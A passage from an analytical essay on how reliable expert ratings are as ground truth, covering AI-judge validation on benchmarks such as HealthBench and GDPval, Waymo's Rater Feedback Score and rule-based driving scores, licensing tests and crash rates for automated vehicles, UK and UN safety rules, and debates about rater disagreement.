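| MKA | Whether a file meets a factual criterion | .996 |
| Forum AI | Which of six types a cited source belongs to | .83 |
| Forum AI | Whether an answer is neutral | .72 |
| Forum AI | Which way a partisan answer leans | .65 |
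| MedHELM | How good a medical output is, on a rating scale | .43 |
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | about .35 to .42, ignoring ties |
| HealthBench | Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | about .38 |

Borgohain and Mariathas report an intraclass correlation of .43 for MedHELM, another medical benchmark, which is not far from HealthBench's .38. They contrast the .43 with the 2.4% in their own analysis and suggest that HealthBench's yes-or-no format may have hidden some structure. But the .38 is the closer equivalent, because the 2.4% is the share of variance due to physicians' leniency, where lower is better, while a higher intraclass correlation is better.

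### Checking an AI judge against experts

Most of these benchmarks also have an AI judge. To validate it, researchers have several experts grade the same outputs independently, then have the AI judge grade them too. If the judge agrees with the experts about as often as the experts agree with each other, researchers often describe it as performing at the human level.

| Benchmark | Experts with each other | AI judge with experts |
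|---|---|---|
| MKA, same verdict | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| GDPval, same preference | 71% | 66% |
| Business cases, scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |

Patwardhan and colleagues describe their grader's agreement as only 5% below the experts'. Two raters would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader was 16 points above, or about three quarters as far. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

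In the business cases, the AI judge came close to the human level of agreement mainly because the humans agreed so little. Ten answers and three graders give 30 pairs of scores, so 46.7% is about 14 pairs and 40% is about 12. The AI judge was also more lenient than the humans, by 6.4 percentage points on average.

After scoring the answers themselves, the business graders looked at the AI's scores and rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. This is much weaker evidence than independent agreement. Many of those scores differed from the grader's own by more than ten points, so people evidently accept a range of scores for the same answer. A driving examiner might likewise find a colleague's verdict defensible after reading the reasons, even if the examiner would have reached a different one alone.

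A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling. Suppose every case has a right answer and experts make mistakes independently. If two physicians agree 78% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.874² + 0.126² = 0.78). A perfect judge would then agree with each physician about 87% of the time, while a judge that agreed with them 78% of the time would be only as accurate as one physician.

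OpenAI reported that its GPT-4.1 model agreed with HealthBench's physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the limit on GPT-4.1's score mostly to the physicians' disagreement. But if the assumptions above hold, a better judge could score noticeably higher. For GDPval, the same assumptions imply that the experts were right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%, a gap of about seven points, compared with five between the agreement figures.

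The weakest assumption in this calculation is that physicians and the AI judge make mistakes independently. If both rate long, confident answers too highly, they will make some of the same mistakes, and their agreement will make the judge look more accurate than it is. The calculation also assumes that a right answer exists, which is doubtful for matters of taste, such as the layout of a slide.

An AI judge's mistakes can also distort scores more than the same number of mistakes by a panel. The 186 HealthBench physicians each had their own tendencies, which partly cancel out in an average, but when one AI judge grades every answer, its tendencies affect every score. Singh and colleagues found that their judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had failed, but failed only 2.1% of those that most had passed. It sometimes gave credit because a correct value appeared somewhere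 in the file, even though the model had chosen a different one.

Validation statistics can also be hard to compare. Goldfarb and colleagues checked their judge against a consensus label, which a senior expert decided whenever the first two experts disagreed. They used F1, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. On whether a news source was state-controlled, the two experts had an alpha of .69, while the judge's F1 was .97. These figures don't show that the judge outperformed the experts, because few sources in the test were state-controlled, which lowers alpha but has little effect on an F1 averaged over all the sources. The judge also had to match a settled label rather than another person's independent opinion.

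Goldfarb and colleagues then compared their judge with two AI coding agents that had devised their own ways of scoring sources. In identifying bad sources, their judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of .79, compared with .30 and .03 for the agents. Expert guidance helped the judge reproduce the experts' labels. But the experts had labeled the sources by standards the agents never saw, so the test could not show whether the agents' standards were worse or merely different.

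An imperfect judge may still be good enough for comparing systems. Patel and colleagues had models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI grade the same three systems on all 615 business questions. The judges ranked the systems in the same order overall, but gave identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions. Random errors largely cancel over hundreds of questions, so an overall ranking can be stable even when individual scores are unreliable. But agreement among AI judges does not rule out a bias they all share.

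Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards. They also point out that replacing a split verdict with a single label hides cases where the disagreement was reasonable, and they plan to record such cases separately. A judge could then get credit for recognizing that an answer is contestable, and researchers could see how the judge performs when the experts agreed unanimously and when they disagreed. Testing the standards themselves would require a second panel to write its own standards and label the same answers without seeing the first panel's work.

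## Expert ratings as the standard for automated driving

Raters who assess automated driving judge the same behavior as a driving examiner. The closest counterpart of a road test is a dataset that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, released in 2025. Its 4,021 clips show unusual situations, such as a scooter falling over in front of the car or a flock of birds on the road. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate that such situations make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving.

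The benchmark tests a system's planning at one critical moment in each clip. The system receives camera images, the car's recent movements and a general direction, and plans where the car should be over the next five seconds. This is like an examiner stopping a learner at one junction and asking what they would do next. The system does not carry out its plan, so the benchmark does not test how it would handle the consequences.

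### How raters score a path

Raters watch the clip and choose the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A model then generates up to 64 paths the car could take, and software narrows them to a varied group, usually fewer than 12. The raters pick three of these. At least one should be good driving, and the others should represent different decisions, which may be worse.

Each path starts with 10 points, and the raters deduct points for infractions.

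| Infraction | What it covers | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Safety, traffic law, reacting in time | 2 points |
| Minor | Unnecessary braking, inefficient progress | 1 point |

If a path has several faults, raters may deduct more at their discretion. At least one of the three paths must score 6 or more. Waymo treats 6 as the minimum score for safe and feasible driving.

This scheme has no disqualifying error. It counts a collision as a safety infraction, so a path that ended in a collision but had no other fault would still score 8 under the written rules. Raters would probably find a second fault, such as a late reaction, and could then deduct more. But the penalty for the worst errors would depend on each rater's discretion, as it did in California, where offices differed greatly in how often they disqualified drivers.

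### From three ratings to one score

A system's plan will rarely match a rated path exactly, so Waymo needs a rule for giving it a score. The Rater Feedback Score compares the plan with all three paths at two moments, three and five seconds ahead. For each path and each moment, the formula is

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here, s is the raters' score for the path, and d measures how far the plan is from that path. To find d, Waymo divides the sideways distance by a sideways limit and the distance ahead or behind by a second limit, then takes the larger result. If d is 1 or less, the plan gets the path's full score. Above 1, the score falls, reaching a tenth of s when d is 2.

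At 40 km/h or more, the sideways limit is 1 meter at three seconds and 1.8 meters at five. The limits ahead and behind are four times as large. At lower speeds, all of these limits shrink, to as little as half their full size.

Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist at 40 km/h, and the raters gave 9 points to a path that slows down and stays behind. A system also plans to slow down, but less. After three seconds it would be 2 meters ahead of the rated path, within the 4-meter limit, so it gets 9. After five seconds it would be 10.8 meters ahead, which is 1.5 times the 7.2-meter limit, so d is 1.5 and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.5, or 2.8. If neither of the other two rated paths gives a higher score at either moment, the plan's result is the average of 9 and 2.8, or 5.9.

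Waymo applies a floor of 4 only after choosing the best match at each moment and averaging the two scores. If it had raised the 2.8 to 4 first, the result would have been 6.5. A plan that scored 2.8 at both moments would get a 4.

Because of the floor, a system that copies a path rated 1 gets the same score as one whose plan resembles none of the three paths. The second plan might be terrible, or it might be a good one that no rater considered. The limits also let a plan keep its full score when it is 1.8 meters to the side of the best path after five seconds, even though that distance could decide whether the car passes a cyclist or hits them.

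### Evidence that the score measures good driving

Xu and colleagues report no inter-rater agreement and do not compare scores with crashes. They validate the score by showing that models they expected to be better do score higher. A basic model scored 7.14. Training it on Waymo's unusual scenes raised its score to 7.22, adding images from more cameras raised it to 7.30, and having it generate several plans for each scene raised it to 7.39.

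Like comparing novices with experienced drivers in a road test, this does not show whether the score predicts crashes. Training on Waymo's recordings could have taught the model Waymo's style of driving as well as better driving, and either could explain the first improvement.

Researchers could get stronger evidence from a simulator in which the system's plans control the car. If systems with higher Rater Feedback Scores also had fewer collisions there, the ratings would have some predictive validity, at least for simulated driving.

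### Small differences between systems

The systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail averaged between 7.54 and 7.99 on the 1,505 test scenes. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is less than half the penalty for one minor infraction. The averages alone don't show whether the lowest-scoring system makes frequent minor mistakes or occasional serious ones. It could commit one extra minor infraction in 44% of scenes. Or it could drive as well as the highest-scoring system in 93% of scenes and get the minimum score of 4 in the other 7%, where the highest-scoring system gets a perfect 10.

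Scores have risen slowly since then. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report the highest published result, 8.135. They took an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and trained a small controller to set how strongly the reasoning influences the plan. The next best system they list scored 8.079. *NativeDrive* (2026), published a month later, reports 7.86.

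The lead of 0.056 at the top of the current ranking may owe as much to luck in training as to better methods. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, trained the same model twice, changing only the random numbers used during training. The two versions scored 7.998 and 7.945, a gap of 0.054.

Rater error could also cause small gaps, but its effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose the raters' score for each scene is off by about 1 point in a random direction, and the errors in different scenes are unrelated. The typical error in the average over 1,505 scenes is then 1 ÷ √1,505, or about 0.026 points. The official score is the mean of 11 category averages, which gives scenes in small categories more weight and makes the error somewhat larger. The error would still be far too small to explain the range from 7.54 to 7.99, but it could matter for a lead of 0.056.

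A rater who deducts an extra half point from every path also does little harm to the ranking, because every system loses about the same amount. Errors that favor one way of driving do distort the ranking. Suppose ten raters divide the scenes among themselves, and each rater's taste typically shifts the scores of brisk systems by 0.3 points, up or down, relative to cautious ones. Averaging across the ten raters would reduce the error to about 0.3 ÷ √10, or 0.09 points, but having each rater score more scenes would not reduce it further.

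Biases that all the raters share do not cancel out. One likely source is hindsight, because Waymo's raters can move forward in the recording to see what other road users did next. A path that passes a parked van too fast may look harmless if nobody stepped out from behind it. The raters could make the same mistake in every such scene, and adding more raters would not help unless some of them judged the paths without seeing what happened next.

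### Training on the ratings

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the Rater Feedback Score as a reward. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of unusual scenes from Waymo. Then they used reinforcement learning on the 479 scenes for which Waymo had published ratings. For each scene, the model produced eight plans, and training made the plans that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

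The model's score on the hidden test scenes rose from 7.91 to 7.99, and it won first place in Waymo's 2025 challenge. The improvement equals avoiding one minor infraction in every 12 or 13 scenes. It is only slightly larger than the difference in score between Li and colleagues' two identical models, so some of it may be luck. But Rowe and colleagues trained another version on 416 of the rated scenes and found clear gains on the 63 they had held back.

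Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works particularly well when the reward matches the measure used for evaluation. Another system, AutoVLA, gained less from a reward based on distance from the recorded path. But training on a score is to be expected to raise that score. Poutine's results on the hidden scenes show that it learned something general about what Waymo's raters prefer, but they don't show whether it would have fewer crashes, because the same rating scheme supplied both the reward and the test.

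The floor also limits what a system can learn from this reward. If all eight plans for a scene score 4, none is above average, so the model can't learn which are merely poor and which are dangerous. Developers whose priority is avoiding the worst errors would need a reward that distinguishes dangerous plans from poor ones.

### Imitating human drivers

Developers can avoid using raters by treating a recorded drive as the right answer. They usually measure the average distance between the system's planned path and the path the car took. This is cheap because every recorded drive supplies an answer, but it penalizes a system for any other choice, even a sensible one. If the driver passed an obstacle on the left, a plan to wait behind it counts as a large error.

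Among 19 systems submitted to Waymo's benchmark, those with smaller distances had only slightly higher Rater Feedback Scores. The recorded drives don't get perfect scores either. Rowe and colleagues report that they score 8.13 on the validation scenes. Seo and Joa's system scored 8.30 on 358 of those scenes, so by this measure it may plan better than the recorded cars drove. Waymo's automated system was in control for some of the recordings, however, so they don't show only human driving.

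A third approach scores paths by fixed rules. One widely used rule-based score, PDMS, comes from simulating a plan among the recorded traffic. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, give its components, each between 0 and 1:

score = no at-fault collision × staying on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Published results multiply this by 100. The first two components work like disqualifying errors, because a zero for either makes the whole score zero.

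Rao and colleagues used the score to look for alternatives to the paths human drivers took. They bent each recorded path forward, backward and sideways in thousands of small ways, then kept a varied set of those that scored at least 95 and passed extra safety checks. They found such alternatives in 95,998 scenes, and in 55% of these, at least one scored higher than the human's path.

This does not mean that the humans drove badly in half the scenes, because a search with thousands of attempts per scene will often find a path that scores slightly higher. Almost every human path that scored below 95 lost points only for progress. The human had not gone as far as was possible under the rules, perhaps because of a child on the pavement, which the rules did not take into account. The simulated traffic also keeps following the recording, so the score does not reflect how other drivers would have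 reacted to a faster car.

Overall scores follow the same pattern. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a score of 94.8 for human drivers, who averaged 87.5 for progress. With full marks for everything else, they would have scored (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or 94.8%, so slower progress accounts for essentially all the points they lost. A planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8, with 91.5 for progress. Its extra progress added about 1.7 points, more than its 1-point lead. Whether it drove better than the humans therefore depends on whether going faster was the right choice.

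Rules can also be wrong in emergencies. Xu and colleagues point out that leaving the road may be the safest way to avoid a crash, yet PDMS penalizes it heavily. *SUV* (2026) explains that a later version of the score allows for such cases by waiving a component if the human driver scored zero on it in the same scene. The score's designers therefore still rely on human driving to decide when their rules do not apply.

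### A licensing test without raters

Another option is to put the system in dangerous situations and count collisions. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a Driver Licensing Test with 14 scenarios, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The scenarios represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of urban driving they studied.

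Each scenario has between 33 and 84 cases, which vary in how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. The researchers left out cases that would require harder braking than any human driver in their data had managed. The system attempts each case three times. If it collides in any attempt, it fails the case, the scenario and the whole test.

The open-source driving system Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in simulation. It failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, but passed all 50 with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A developer can learn much more from these results than from an average score of 7.9.

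The test is also very strict. It includes three attempts at each of 723 cases, or 2,169 attempts in all, so a system that collided at random in one attempt out of 1,000 would have only about an 11% chance of passing. Testing real cars on this scale is harder. On a test track, a Tesla passed all ten cases tried, but a car that failed one case in five would also pass ten in a row about 11% of the time.

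Nobody has to judge whether a collision occurred, but people still use judgment to choose the scenarios and set their difficulty. The pass rule also counts only faults that cause a collision. A car could pass while driving so hesitantly that it holds up everyone behind it, or breaking traffic laws that the scenarios don't cover.

### Crash rates

A licensing test measures how a system handles dangerous situations, but not how often it gets into them. So Liu and colleagues added a second test, in which the system drives through simulated city traffic. They made risky behavior by other road users more common than in reality, then corrected for this when calculating the crash rate. Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan.

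Estimates like this depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Counting crashes on real roads avoids this problem, but crashes are rare. To be 95% confident that a system crashes less often than Michigan's drivers, a company would need about a million miles without a crash. Deaths are much rarer, so showing that a system causes fewer of them takes far longer.

Waymo has driven enough miles for some comparisons with human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the British government, cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. A separate analysis of 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries.

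This is far more direct evidence of safety than any rating, although both analyses used Waymo's own data and cover only one company in the United States. The results don't validate the Rater Feedback Score, because the research systems on the benchmark are not the ones driving Waymo's fleet. Crash rates also arrive too late for the first decision about whether to allow a system on the road, and after a major software update, the old figures may no longer describe the current system.

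### The careful and competent driver

British law holds human drivers to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this standard to software. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

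The government published a draft in June 2026 that set the standard at "equivalent". *Automated vehicles* argues that this is already better than average, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the rest of the Act to take effect in late 2027.

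Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government decided against one because Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce enough data, a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and collision figures would not be available when officials had to decide. The draft instead describes behavior, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather.

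The government expects vehicles that behave this way to make the roads safer. Road tests for humans depend on the same assumption, but the evidence that their scores predict crashes is weak. The assumption may hold better for automated vehicles because software does not get tired or show off to friends. Its driving in a test may therefore be closer to its everyday driving, though a short test will still miss most rare errors.

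Attempts to define the standard more precisely have drawn on driving examiners. DVSA worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training program for examiners. Any disagreement among examiners about good driving could therefore carry over into the standard for automated vehicles.

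The Secretary of State for Transport is legally responsible for deciding whether a vehicle meets the British standard. But officials at the Vehicle Certification Agency will do much of the assessment, since *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* names the agency as the authorisation authority. The agency already assesses vehicles for driverless pilots. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials audit the company's procedures, review its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and run spot checks in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

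International rules take a similar approach. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two instruments for automated driving. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must show this through an audited safety case. Both also prohibit systems that keep learning as they drive, so the software on the road should be what the authorities assessed.

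UN News (2026) reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month, while the British government, shortly before the vote, expected them to take effect in early 2027. The two dates may refer to different legal instruments. National authorities will still have to decide whether each vehicle meets the standard, and they could disagree about the same evidence. Two authorities could assess the same safety case independently, as two examiners can mark the same drive, to find out how much the verdict depends on the assessor.

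## When can an expert rating count as ground truth?

Two national authorities could reach opposite verdicts on the same automated vehicle without either being wrong, if the verdicts serve different purposes. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing the sources, the categories and the raters. In their example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74% of the time. When the researchers merged the types into five and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. Which set of labels is correct depends on what the map is for.

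### Three meanings

A rating may estimate a fact that exists whatever the raters think, such as whether a car crossed a white line. An error is then a difference between the rating and the fact, and all the raters can be wrong together. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe such ratings with a model from survey research:

rating = true value + difficulty of the item + rater's lasting tendencies + passing circumstances

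An expert rating may count as ground truth when the rating itself decides the outcome. Someone who passes the British driving test is qualified because the examiner passed them. Under section 90 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a court can decide only whether the test followed the regulations. The government's guidance, *Appeal your driving test*, gives examples of valid grounds, such as a missing eyesight check or less than 30 minutes on the road, but does not include disagreement with the examiner's judgment among them.

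Examiners can make errors that are not procedural. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), explains why, using the example of a cricket scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but a scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has still made a mistake, because the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning. Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game, "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so no ruling could be right or wrong.

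Like the cricket scorer, British examiners have to use judgment and nobody can overturn the result, but DVSA's definitions of faults still bind them. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) describes a similar distinction that another legal philosopher, Ronald Dworkin, drew between decisions that nobody can review and decisions that no standard controls.

Some AI ratings are closer to scorer's discretion. If people pick the better of two answers without any criteria, they have no rule to misapply. Hart points out that players of his imaginary game could only predict the scorer's rulings, and a reward model trained on such choices can likewise only predict what people will pick. An AI judge with a rubric, however, could apply it more accurately than the people who supplied the grades.

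Finally, a rating may stand in for a later outcome, such as whether a driver will crash. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, call measures that predict safety "leading" and measures that confirm it "lagging". They expect that companies will have to launch self-driving cars before enough lagging data exist. An error in this kind of rating is a wrong prediction, but one crash does not show that a pass was wrong. Even a driver with only a 5% chance of crashing will sometimes crash, so the ratings have to be checked against the outcomes of many drivers.

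| Purpose of the rating | What counts as an error | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fact | The rating differs from the fact | A recording or an instrument |
| Set the standard | The rater breaks the procedure or misapplies the written rule | A review of the test and the marking |
| Stand in for an outcome | People with good ratings fare no better than people with bad ones | Later records for many people |

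### Three hard cases

Suppose a candidate drives fast past a parked van with a child behind it, and neither of two examiners notices the child. The examiners agree that the drive was safe, but both are wrong. The pass is still legally final, and it may even correctly predict that the candidate will drive safely in future, if they normally slow down for parked vans.

Statistics on rater error can miss such cases. When Chew and colleagues applied their model to real data, they used the raters' consensus as the true value, so a mistake that every rater shared would not have counted as an error.

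Under the Poisson model, a borderline learner who averages 0.7 failing errors per test passes about half the time. That average is a fact about her, but there is no further fact about whether she is "really" a pass or a fail. If one examiner fails her on Monday and another passes her on Thursday, both may have recorded exactly what happened. The pass gives her a licence despite the earlier fail. But the two verdicts can't both be good forecasts of her crash risk, which has hardly changed since Monday.

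In each of the 25 split verdicts in Bjørnskau's Norwegian experiment, one of the two examiners was wrong only if the rules determined the correct verdict. Hart thought every rule has an "open texture", meaning that in borderline cases the person applying it must make a choice. Some of the 25 drives may have been borderline cases.

Physicians can disagree even when they have the same facts and make no mistakes. In an invented example, an AI system advises someone with mild chest pain to see a doctor within the week. Two physicians agree that the chance of a heart attack is 1%. If a missed heart attack is r times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, sending the patient in is worthwhile when the chance exceeds

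1 ÷ (1 + r).

The first physician sets r at 200, which gives a threshold of 0.5%, and marks the advice as dangerous. The second sets it at 50, which gives about 2%, and marks it as fine. A hospital could adopt one threshold as policy, and a physician who ignored it would then be in error. Patient records could show how many missed heart attacks and wasted trips each policy leads to, but not how many wasted trips are worth accepting to catch one heart attack.

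Raters can disagree because they weigh risks differently or because one of them was careless. To separate the two, Chew and colleagues let the correct label differ between raters and count a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejects it. They used a dataset in which four people judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the answers without knowing who had written them.

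In the resulting models, a typical label had about an 18% chance of differing from the consensus, but only about a 7% chance of being rejected later by the rater who gave it. With only four raters, the 7% estimate is very uncertain (2% to 21%), but it suggests that many of the disagreements reflected the raters' considered opinions.

Chew and colleagues also propose checking whether a task has one shared truth by having raters approve or reject each other's labels. If approval depends mainly on the item, the raters seem to share a standard and to find some items hard. If it depends on who gave the label and who reviews it, they seem to have different standards. HealthBench's file of physicians' grades can't support either analysis, because no physician went back to a case.

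### The argument for using ratings as targets

The case for training and testing AI systems against expert ratings has four premises:

1. Experts recognize competent work.
2. They agree with each other closely enough.
3. The work they see is representative of the rest.
4. Their scores track what matters.

A licence decision can be legally valid even if the last two claims are false. A developer generally needs all four to be true, because the aim is to build a system that does well when no expert is checking.

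In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenge the idea that experts are better judges. They asked medical experts and a crowd of paid online workers which medical relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed between two terms. The crowd was slightly more accurate on average, at .81 against .79. Experts often marked a relation because they knew it to be true, even if the sentence did not state it.

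However, the crowd outscored the experts overall only because of one of the 12 relations, "associated with", on which the experts scored .31. Across the other 11, the experts averaged .84 and the crowd .80. The task also tested close reading more than medical knowledge. The study shows why it is worth checking that experts are answering the intended question, but it is only weak evidence that physicians can't recognize bad medical advice. Driving examiners clearly distinguished novices from experienced drivers, although they penalized some habits that experienced drivers share.

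The evidence that experts don't agree closely is stronger. Chance-corrected agreement was about .4 for both the Norwegian examiners and HealthBench's physicians. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of .25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Developers can average several raters' scores or write more detailed instructions, but Aroyo and Welty warn that instructions can remove disagreement without improving the labels. Under one set of guidelines, for example, a sentence saying Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital counted as placing her in the capital.

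Conventions like these can be useful. DVSA's ban on marking one error twice, for example, makes results fairer. They cause harm when someone treats a label that follows a convention as a record of fact. High agreement supports the second premise only if the raters would still defend their labels without the instructions, or if the instructions are the standard the developer wants.

Representativeness was a serious weakness of the British test, where more than a third of candidates got a different result when they took it again a few days later. AI developers can collect far more than one session, but a large sample can still be unrepresentative. Högberg and colleagues cite research on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, in which sampling pictures differently from the same source changed models' accuracy considerably.

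Rare events are even harder to sample. Koopman and Wagner note that 100 million miles of driving data would miss many of the types of event that happen, on average, once in 100 million miles. By the Poisson formula, about 37% of these types would be missing. If there were 100 types, the 37 or so missing ones would together occur about once every 2.7 million miles. More sampling therefore makes the third premise hold for common situations, but not for the rare ones in which the worst failures may occur.

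The fourth premise has the least support from driving, since road-test scores are at best weakly related to crashes. Noisy crash records and the lack of data on people who failed can explain why the evidence is weak, but they don't make it stronger. AI developers may be better able to test the premise when the outcome is frequent and quick to observe, such as whether a program runs, but then they could often use the outcome itself as the target.

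Even if all four premises hold for a system's current answers, they may fail after training changes those answers to earn higher ratings. The argument requires them to hold after training too.

### From examining drivers to rating AI

An examiner sees a drive once, from one seat, but an AI system's answers can be saved and graded many times. A developer could have ten physicians grade each answer, then have the same physicians regrade some of them a month later. The developer could also have the system answer every prompt repeatedly. This design would separate the effects of harsh raters, inconsistent raters and an inconsistent system on the scores, which no driving study has fully done. The main obstacle is the price of experts' time.

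Driving examiners judge beginners at something they do well themselves, but human labels are used to build AI systems that should surpass humans, which Högberg and colleagues describe as a conundrum. The problem is less serious when checking work is easier than doing it. Someone who couldn't design a bridge may be able to verify a calculation in the plans. When raters can't follow the work, however, they may have to rely on outward signs of quality, such as a confident tone or a neat layout, and their ratings would then be weak evidence of whether the work is right.

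People and AI systems may also differ in which abilities go together. Koopman and Wagner point out that road tests barely examine common sense or the ability to handle new situations. Licensing covers these indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and a short observation by an examiner. They think this is enough for people because we have long experience of how human abilities develop, and because insurance is compulsory. They know of no comparable test of a machine's judgment.

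Their argument is not based on an experiment, but it fits the results of Liu and colleagues' licensing test, in which Autoware.Universe handled pedestrians at crosswalks but not oncoming vehicles in its lane. An examiner who saw a learner handle pedestrians perfectly would reasonably expect the learner to react to an oncoming car.

The methods for measuring reliability apply well to AI because they do not depend on who or what produced the work. The evidence on how well ratings predict later behavior is harder to apply, and ratings could predict an AI's behavior better or worse than they predict a person's. Software may lack the general competence that an examiner takes for granted in a person, but it also won't take risks to impress friends in the car, as a human driver might.

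### Disagreement as information

Many researchers think developers should stop trying to eliminate disagreement among raters. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and call disagreement a "vital sociotechnical signal" that the usual idea of ground truth treats as noise.

Aroyo and Welty's examples show how disagreement among annotators can be informative. All their annotators agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". They split over a sentence about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. The split shows that the second sentence is a poor example of any relation, which a single label would hide. With about 15 workers per sentence, the pattern of answers became stable. Aroyo and Welty could also identify careless workers, because they disagreed with nearly all the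 others on almost every sentence.

They go too far when they claim that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to consensus. Their method works just as well without this claim, which makes it hard to say what the two examiners missed when they agreed that nobody was behind the van.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers and "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. She thinks it makes sense to assume a single correct answer when raters judge whether a picture contains a bird, but often not when they judge whether a comment is toxic. She acknowledges that the problem of separating errors from real variation remains unsolved.

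Keeping the variation changes how developers score a system. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, recommend comparing the system's probabilities with the spread of human answers. One measure is cross-entropy, where lower is better:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of raters choosing a label × ln of the system's probability for that label)

Suppose seven of ten physicians say that an answer meets a criterion and three say it does not. Under log loss, where lower is better, an AI judge that gives "met" a probability of 70% scores 0.61, and one that gives it 99% scores 1.39. If the developer had replaced the ten opinions with the majority label, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.01, and the overconfident judge would rank first.

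Basile, Fell and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in which systems that allowed for disagreement nearly always had the best cross-entropy. This is encouraging but hardly surprising, since cross-entropy improves when a system's predictions match the spread of opinion.

Borgohain and Mariathas also favor keeping every physician's grade, so that people using a benchmark can tell a wrong answer from one that matches the minority view. But two grades per case, the usual number in HealthBench, give little information about how much physicians disagree. If 80% of physicians would say "met", two picked at random would still agree 68% of the time.

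### When a decision needs one answer

A licensing agency has to grant or refuse a licence, and a car has to brake or keep going. Hart notes that appointing a scorer settles matters quickly and finally, at the risk that some rulings will be wrong. Without a final ruling, a candidate could dispute a fail indefinitely.

Averaging opinions can also be worse than choosing one. If half the raters would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it. Even with a full record of opinions showing that 70% of physicians consider some advice safe, a developer still has to decide whether to let the system give it.

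Basile, Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many opinions and then reduce them to one label, for example by a weighted vote. In the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and testing. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that the strong form costs more, does not fit standard methods and makes evaluation harder.

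Forcing a definite answer does more damage in stored data than at the moment of decision. Högberg and colleagues describe a popular mushroom dataset whose creator put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. That is a safe rule for someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom. But the dataset no longer shows which species are known to be poisonous and which are uncertain, so its users can't choose to treat the uncertain ones differently.

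Someone also has to choose the rule openly, or the selection of raters will determine it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on the preferences of about 40 contractors, whom its researchers called "clearly not representative" of the people the system would affect. If a developer hires mostly physicians who would send a patient to hospital at a 0.5% risk, the system will learn that threshold, even though nobody chose it.

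## What rating errors do to AI training and evaluation

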